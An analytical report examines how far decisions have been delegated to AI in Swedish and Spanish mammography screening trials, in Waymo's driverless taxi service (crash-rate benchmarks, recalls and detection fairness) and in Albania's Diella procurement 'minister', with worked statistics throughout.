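Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists read each scan and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a consensus meeting settles difficult cases. European guidelines recommend this *double reading* because a second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but the gain is small for the work involved. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so a programme that screens 100,000 women does 100,000 extra readings to find about 44 more cancers. Many countries are short of radiologists to do these readings.

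The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

### What the software decided

The software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or higher. A radiologist still read every scan and decided whether to recall the woman. This was a partial delegation, because the software could cancel a second reading without anyone reviewing that choice case by case, but it did not determine the diagnosis.

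The developers trained and tested Transpara on more than 200,000 examinations, using biopsies to confirm the cancers. A biopsy is a much more valid measure of cancer than an arrest is of crime. Some of the images were earlier scans in which radiologists had missed a visible cancer, and a model trained this way can learn to find cancers that radiologists overlook.

The software's influence on the diagnosis is harder to determine. The radiologists saw the score, and Lång and colleagues intended it to influence them. They expected the radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans scored as low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans scored as high-risk. They also told the radiologists to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the radiologists had simply complied, the AI would in effect have decided whether to recall those women. But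 among the first 80,000 participants, the radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women the software had flagged this way, of whom 136 had cancer.

Lång and colleagues also reported how many cancers the AI-supported group's readers found at each level of risk.

| AI score | Readers | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
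| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of scans that still went to a second reader contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group.

This trial had an unusually good human baseline because the same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the same people, although only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

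### Missed cancers and false alarms

If radiologists do not recall a woman, she has no biopsy, so nobody knows at the time whether they were right. This resembles the selective labels problem in bail, except that a missed cancer is usually found eventually. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Even perfect readers could not bring this rate to zero, because some of these tumours develop after the screening. In earlier studies, about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous scan.

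*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening catches. If screening finds $D$ cancers and $I$ interval cancers turn up later, it is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{D}{D+I}$$

*Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly do not recall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the final results. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind those results.

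| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than screening in the control group, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. That leaves 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50.

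The AI probably helped to find some of the 65 cancers early, which is the purpose of screening. Double reading would have found these at the next screening or later. Others may be cases of *overdiagnosis*, in which doctors treat a cancer that would never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raised this concern in 2023, when the AI-supported group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, against 38 in the control group. Once a tumour is treated, no one can observe what it would have done untreated, so waiting does not solve the selective labels problem here. Leaving out all 65 would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 76.9%, still above the control group's. Later screening rounds should help to separate the two explanations, since they will find fewer cancers in the AI group only if the extra ones were found early.

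### Why "12% fewer" is not a proven reduction

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, states. Much of the coverage still presented it as an effect of the AI. ecancer reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases".

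MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial. Researchers run such a trial to find out whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin they have fixed in advance. The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the work that AI would save. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true ratio that are reasonably compatible with the data. A standard approximation gives the same interval as the published one:

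$$0.88 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/82 + 1/93}} = 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of 11 cancers or more would appear in about 41% of trials this size. The press also reported fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, but those counts are even smaller, and Gommers and colleagues present them only as a description.

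The 20% margin is a value judgement. Twenty percent of the control group's rate is 0.35 per 1,000, so the researchers would accept up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for far fewer readings. With a margin of 15%, the same data would have failed the test. A health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably want a stricter margin, and one with long waits for results might accept a looser one.

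Even so, the result is a good argument for adopting the method. It most likely reduces missed cancers slightly, the data make a large increase unlikely, and the reading work falls by almost half. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI support.

### What MASAI cannot show

MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Such deaths are rare and come years after a scan, so a trial of this size with two years of follow-up could hardly have detected a difference. The trial also covered only one round of screening, and the benefit may shrink in later rounds.

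The trial used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and radiologists at a single unit, most of them experienced, read all the scans. American clinics usually have one reader per scan, so they have no second reading to eliminate. The trial also introduced triage and the marks on suspicious spots together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The trial also cannot show whether the system works equally well for every ethnic group, because the researchers did not record ethnicity. The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, which is reassuring but doesn't answer that question. If the software scored one group's scans too low, women in that group would also lose their second reader, and good overall figures could hide the problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system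 on 115,973 mammograms from England's public health service and found no systematic demographic disparities. That is encouraging for Google's system, but a Swedish region using Transpara would need to test Transpara itself for disparities.

### Removing the last reader

Letting software clear the scans with scores of 1 to 7 is an obvious next step. A radiologist who reads 50 scans an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, would spend about 100 hours on these scans for each cancer she found. Researchers had considered the idea well before MASAI. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019) simulated it on 2,652 existing scans. Clearing every scan with a score of 5 or lower removed 47% of the work and lost 7% of the cancers that radiologists would have had a chance to find. Clearing only scores of 1 and 2 removed 17% of the work and lost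 1% of those cancers.

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, has since tested AI-only clearing on 31,301 women. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, each scan went through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, Transpara labelled scans it scored from 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The software cleared 19,917 scans by itself, which reduced the number of readings by 63.6%.

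The AI procedure found 228 cancers and the ordinary one found 198. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, an increase too large for the trial's 5% margin. The AI procedure found 54 cancers that the ordinary one missed, but missed 24 that the ordinary one found. Eleven of those 24 were in scans that the software had cleared.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 to 54, because 13 more cancers would also have gone unnoticed, even though radiologists had looked at those women's scans.

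The higher total also does not justify removing the reader. The gain came from the scans that radiologists read with AI support, while AI-only clearing missed 11 cancers. If two radiologists had also read the cleared scans in the ordinary way, the total would have been 239. Only the time it saves could justify AI-only clearing.

That saving is large. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two readers had spotted the cancer in 91% of the cleared cases (10 of 11). A single reader would therefore have caught about six of the 11 on average, after reading 19,917 scans. At 50 scans an hour, that is about 66 hours of work per cancer. A hospital that spent those hours on women with symptoms might well find more cancers. If it used the saving only to cut its budget, the women with the missed cancers would be the ones harmed.

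Two other studies tested AI as the only reader of every scan and reached different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial that used different software, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which was enough to show non-inferiority. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that AI alone did worse overall than double reading with consensus meetings in a Swiss screening programme, even after the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of machine.

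### Objections to AI-only clearing

Gommers told ecancer that MASAI does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist read every scan. This is true, but the trial had no AI-only group, so it is not evidence against replacing them either. Similarly, no woman in the Córdoba trial depended on the software alone, because two radiologists also read every scan without AI. Doctors could treat a cancer that either procedure had found, so the trial could not measure interval cancers. The count of eleven cancers in cleared scans therefore includes only those the radiologists noticed, and they may have missed others.

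The software also lacks some information that radiologists have. A woman may tell staff that she has felt a lump, and Swedish radiologists recall her if they cannot safely call the scan normal. In the MASAI safety analysis, self-reported symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among scans with scores of 1 to 9. A programme could therefore send every scan from a woman with symptoms to a radiologist, whatever its score.

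Regulators have also not approved AI-only clearing. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's American clearance nor its European certificate covers this use, and that doctors should not base decisions about patients solely on the software. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Córdoba researchers themselves want more work on the legal and safety questions. In Hall's article, the radiologist Wendie Berg says that American patients and doctors are not ready for AI readings without a radiologist's oversight.

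A cautious programme can instead use AI only to add human review, never to reduce it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the UK's GEMINI study, in which two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman but the AI flagged her scan, a panel of senior readers reviewed it. This protects women when the software misses a cancer, but the extra reviews add work to a service that is already short of staff.

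### Changes to software and equipment

A trial tests one version of a program with the X-ray machines in use at the time, and manufacturers update both. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* explains that AI products mostly use images that the X-ray machine has already processed for human viewing. A new sharpening setting could therefore change the AI's scores even if the images still looked fine to a radiologist. When Google's system ran on live cases at 12 British sites, the scans differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset its thresholds.

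Transpara's manufacturer had calibrated it to put about a tenth of scans at each of its ten scores, so about 70% should have scored 7 or less. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 76% did. The difference did little harm because a radiologist read all of these scans, but if the AI alone had cleared them, about 2,500 more scans than expected would have gone unread.

Spot checks would be a weak safeguard. If one cleared scan in 5,000 contains a cancer that a radiologist could find, a hospital that rereads 5,000 cleared scans a year should expect to find one. If a faulty update doubled the rate, the hospital should expect to find two, but it couldn't distinguish that increase from chance. To be reasonably sure of the fault, it would need to reread roughly 100,000 scans, where it would expect 40 cancers instead of 20. Interval cancers would also reveal the fault, but up to two years later.

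Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run each new software version on scans whose outcomes they already know. This is a good test of a software update, but it can't test a new X-ray machine because all the stored images come from the old one. After changing machines, a programme could monitor the share of scans that receive each score, which would show a shift within weeks. If the scores shifted, the programme could return to human reading until someone had explained why.

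The Córdoba results suggest that equipment matters. Nine of the 11 cancers in cleared scans were in tomosynthesis, a type of mammogram that builds up a three-dimensional picture. That is about one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans, compared with one per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The numbers are tiny, and radiologists may see more in three dimensions, but a hospital should not assume that a threshold tested on one kind of image is safe for the other.

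### Loss of clinical skill

A screening programme can return to human reading only if its radiologists can still do it. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reports warnings that radiologists who leave normal mammograms to AI could become less familiar with what normal looks like. They would still get plenty of practice with cancer. In MASAI, a radiologist who read only scans with scores of 8 or more would have seen one cancer in every 39 scans, compared with one in 164 overall. But they could become worse at recognising unusual but harmless features, and would then presumably recall more healthy women.

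There is little direct evidence that using AI erodes doctors' skills, and it comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that measured loss of skill. After the clinics in that study introduced AI, doctors who performed colonoscopies without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the clinics may explain part of the fall, and nobody has shown the same effect in mammography.

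Even if a radiologist still reads every scan, they may come to rely on the AI score shown with it. Lång and colleagues found no increase in false alarms that would suggest automation bias, but they warn that good trial results could make radiologists trust the software too much. A programme could have its radiologists regularly read old scans without AI, including some with known cancers, and compare their results from year to year.

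Staff numbers may be a more immediate problem than skill. If Córdoba adopted AI-only clearing and then had to switch the software off, its radiologists would face nearly three times as many readings the next day. A hospital that had let its spare radiologists go would have to suspend part of its screening if it withdrew the system.

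## Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. In the Swedish screening trial a radiologist still read every scan, but a car that has to brake for a child can't wait for anyone to approve. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that these cars are at Level 4 on the industry's automation scale. The system does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as on particular streets. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is an American research body.)

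### What the car decides and what remote staff can do

The cars carry cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software combines these readings with a detailed map, predicts where nearby people and vehicles will move, and keeps choosing a speed and a path.

A car that cannot make sense of a scene can contact a person. Waymo describes this *remote assistance* as a source of extra information in unusual situations. The company says staff can answer a question or propose a path, but the car controls steering and braking, so staff can't brake for a pedestrian the car has failed to notice. Outsiders can't confirm this division of labour from federal crash records, which do not distinguish remote assistance from remote driving (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

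Remote staff can also introduce errors. According to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly told it that no children were present.

Waymo may have too few staff to respond when many cars need help at once. When a blackout hit San Francisco in December 2025, its cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. HeadTopics reports that they held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them. Waymo said at the time that its cars had sent more requests for confirmation than its staff could promptly answer. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, nine people can handle them. If a blackout raises that to ten requests per car, the company suddenly needs more than 80 people.

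### Permission in stages

California authorizes driverless cars in steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, and another agency decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Waymo also expanded in steps, opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

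The state can also take permission back. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a rival firm, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company's driverless service never recovered.

In November 2026 the DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to use the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said three cars had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the US, though it said nobody had reported a collision or injury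 in the closed lanes.

The ban still allowed Waymo to drive on city streets, where it has good evidence of safety. The main crash comparisons all leave out freeways, so they were not evidence that its cars could handle a closed freeway lane.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, is by Waymo's own researchers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the cars with human drivers on the same kinds of streets at the same hours. Awan (2026), reposting a Waymo article, says the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study. The main independent study is by Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, but they also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Their study had not yet been peer reviewed when they released it in July 2026. Waymo's safety web page has the most recent figures.

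| | Teoh and colleagues | Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo's web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 127 million | 271.3 million |
| Data up to | December 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
| Fewer injury crashes | 81% (68–89%) | 82% (77–88%) | 82% |
| Fewer crashes with an airbag deployed | – | 86% (80–93%) | 82% |
| Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | – | 90% (78–100%) | 95% |

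The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Waymo's page shows its intervals only as error bars on a chart, but one can estimate them from the crash counts. Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 per million for human drivers. Chance could move a count of 182 by roughly 15% either way, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. For serious injuries or deaths, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, which gives a range of 85% to 99%.

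Waymo's cars avoid intersection crashes better than rear-end crashes. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between its cars and other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from its human benchmark. It counts 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. A car can keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but has little control over the one behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often.

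These figures apply only to Waymo. Other companies don't publish the number of miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS warns that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### How to build a human benchmark

Until June 2025 Waymo had to report even minor scrapes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. NHTSA has since set minimum damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, but human drivers still leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those that injure someone. Waymo's researchers deal with this by raising the human figure. They take police-reported injury crashes and miles driven in the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They then assume that police never hear about 32% of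 injury crashes. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be

$$3.77 \times (1 - 0.32) = 2.56$$

injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%.

Teoh and colleagues adjusted Waymo's figure instead. They read the description of every crash that driverless companies had reported and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. Counting only these crashes, they found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

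The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's page puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Most of the difference presumably comes from where the human miles were driven. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets its taxis use. Waymo's approach is more appropriate in principle, but it makes the benchmark depend on a model. In a rough comparison, Waymo's rate of 0.67, which includes injuries that were only alleged, is still 55% lower than the unadjusted human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found across all four cities.

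Time of day has a similar effect. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 8 at night. If they drive 5% of their miles at night, they average 2.3. A taxi fleet that is exactly as safe but drives 25% of its miles at night would average 3.5. Scanlon and colleagues found that human crash rates would be 41% to 71% higher, depending on the type of crash, if people drove Waymo's mix of places and hours.

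But human drivers crash more at night partly because more of them are drunk or tired. If a passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, comparing Waymo with the average driver at 2 a.m. favors the human alternative. If she would have called an ordinary taxi, the fair comparison is with a sober professional, who is presumably much safer. Teoh and colleagues accept both how people actually drive and how well they could drive as legitimate standards. Waymo replies that there are no public data on crashes and miles driven for taxi drivers or sober drivers. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than people driving recent car models. The study addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are simply newer, but not the one about sober drivers.

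### Empty cars and harms other than crashes

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes by all American driverless operators up to 2024. Among the more severe crashes, 66% of those involving human drivers injured somebody, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. Some of the driverless cars were empty and had nobody inside to injure. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

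Jang studied how severe crashes were, not how often they happened, so the result doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good reply because it shows that the cars have fewer hard collisions, rather than just fewer people in them.

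Another objection is that Waymo's cars add traffic. Streetsblog USA (2026) cites a report that they spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused more crashes overall. Its own figures would support a stronger claim. If its injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, it could drive about 5.5 miles for every human mile it replaces before injuries went up. But this calculation applies only to trips that replace driving. If a passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, every mile the taxi drives adds some risk.

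Streetsblog USA also objects that collision counts leave out incidents in which cars block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. A patient may die because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, without any crash appearing in Waymo's data.

### How many miles would show fewer deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to learn about them. If a fleet's true death rate is $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda m}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

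$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers, based on the American death rate at the time of 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, and NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was 1.20. At that rate, a fleet would need 250 million miles without a death, or 500 million to show that it was twice as safe as human drivers.

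Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles, but the calculation based on the national death rate does not settle whether they match human drivers on fatal crashes. The national rate covers all roads, including rural highways, while Waymo's data cover city streets. It also counts deaths, while the crash comparisons count vehicles involved, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice in those comparisons. Teoh and colleagues provide a better benchmark. In the cities they studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it matched this rate.

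Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have none about a third of the time. The lack of fatal crashes was therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers.

Waymo's record of no fatal crashes has since ended. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed him. Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the benchmark for human drivers also includes crashes in which someone else hit their vehicle.

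Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its count of about three crashes with serious injury or death includes any fatal crashes, so there should have been at most three fatal crashes by June 2026, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report. The conclusion depends on how many of the crashes in that count were fatal.

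| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With two, the best estimate is a third of the human rate of 2.2, but the upper bound is slightly above the human rate. A benchmark adjusted for Waymo's streets and hours would probably be higher, and might exceed that upper bound. So the evidence shows that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, and suggests, but does not yet prove, that fewer people die.

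Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant, but simulating human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only software would cause.

All these totals combine miles driven by many versions of the software. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each. But the version on the road today may have driven only a small part of the 271 million miles.

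### Errors in every car at once

Every Waymo car with the same software can make the same mistake about school buses, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of the rule doesn't spread to other drivers. Suppose a city has 1,000 taxis, each with a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the faults are independent, about one taxi stalls each day and a tow truck removes it. If the faults have one common cause, the city may see no stalled taxis for nearly three years and then 1,000 in one afternoon, which would block its streets even though the average is the same.

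Because its cars share software, Waymo can also repair them all at once. A "recall" of its cars usually means a software update. One of the two recalls Waymo filed in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something blocked its view of him. Waymo had finished updating the whole fleet 13 days before filing that recall. It had still not finished a remedy for the other recall, which concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, though The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871.

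Updating every car does not guarantee that the update works. In Austin, the school district recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses 19 times, once while a student was crossing the street. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked on 2,895 cars, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation was complete (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

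The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. If the cars had passed 8 stopped buses in 2 million miles before the fix and 12 in 12 million miles after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after a fix that cut the rate by three quarters. NHTSA therefore needs to know how often the cars met a stopped bus, as well as how often they passed one. But the fix didn't eliminate the problem, which Waymo had said was resolved.

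The construction zones are more worrying because Waymo has repeatedly tried to fix the problem. HeadTopics reports that Waymo's cars entered closed zones at least 13 times in five weeks in spring 2026, beginning in Phoenix. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, but cars in the San Francisco area then entered active construction lanes. Waymo issued a recall, which CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* also describes, but by November the DMV had found enough further cases to ban the cars from freeways. A software fix may cover only situations like those its developers tested, whereas a person who learns not to drive past one set of cones will usually apply the lesson to the next.

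In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected that the water on a flooded road ahead might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a fix. Restricting what the cars were allowed to do was quicker than fixing them, and it didn't depend on the fix working.

### Whether the cars detect everyone equally well

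In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she had climbed out of a car stopped in traffic. She had minor injuries. The Waymo car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and the company says it braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph.

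This model compares reactions once a child has appeared. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time. A careful parent might already have been driving at 10 mph, in which case a slower reaction could have been enough.

Some research suggests that pedestrian detection software is less reliable for children. In 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on street photographs and found that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and people with darker skin about 7.5 points more often than people with lighter skin. In a revised version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, they identified age as the main problem. An earlier study by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), also found that detectors performed worse on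 people with darker skin.

Both studies tested research models that process single camera images, not Waymo's system, which also uses radar and lidar and tracks people over time. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should detect dark-skinned pedestrians at night much more easily than a camera does. It helps less with children, because a child half as tall and half as wide as an adult reflects only about a quarter as many laser pulses from the same distance and can be completely hidden behind a parked car.

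Waymo's crash data can't show whether its cars protect pedestrians of different ages and skin colours equally either. The company reports 7 pedestrian injury crashes against a benchmark of 93, but does not break them down by age or skin colour, and 7 is too few to compare groups. If the cars protected everyone equally and each injured pedestrian had a one in five chance of being a child, there would still be about a 15% chance that three or more of the seven were children. A better test would measure how far away the cars first detect pedestrians of different ages and skin colours. This would provide much more data, because the fleet must pass enormous numbers of people every day without hitting them.

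Human drivers do not treat all pedestrians equally. In a small field experiment in Portland, Oregon, published in 2015, Tara Goddard and colleagues found that Black men at a crosswalk waited 32% longer than white men for a driver to stop.

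## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system as his minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. Governments usually buy these through *tenders*, in which the government publishes what it wants, firms bid, and officials choose a winner. Firms have a reason to bribe those officials, and Albania has struggled with corrupt tenders for years. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that the system would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption".

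The software is called Diella, Albanian for "sun". It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital infrastructure, developed it with Microsoft. Anliker reports in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that AKSHI answers directly to the prime minister. The chatbot later acquired an avatar, a woman in traditional northern Albanian dress.

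### Announced powers and actual ones

Rama announced that Diella would "oversee and allocate" all public tenders, according to Arab News' *The first AI government minister*. Tirfax News reported that he also said AI would handle 95% of the procurement process and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026.

The appointment hardly changed Diella's work. A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that Diella was still greeting e-Albania users with simple answers and that there was no evidence of it making decisions. In a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that experts had drafted 450 pages of specifications for an AI-powered procurement system, that the World Bank had approved them, and that the government was ready to start building the system.

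Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on November 17, 2026, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that he said then that work on the new system was beginning, with about six weeks left before his original deadline. His economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has since set a later target of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn, probably 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

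These statements strongly suggest that Diella has never evaluated or awarded a tender, because a government is unlikely to announce that it is starting to build a system it already uses.

Diella may not be the software that ends up evaluating tenders. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, concluded from her enquiries that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for tenders, and described the prime minister's announcement as bordering on public relations. In November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would join Diella and concentrate on procurement (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). If a different system scores the bids, even years of good service from Diella as a chatbot would be little evidence of how well that system works.

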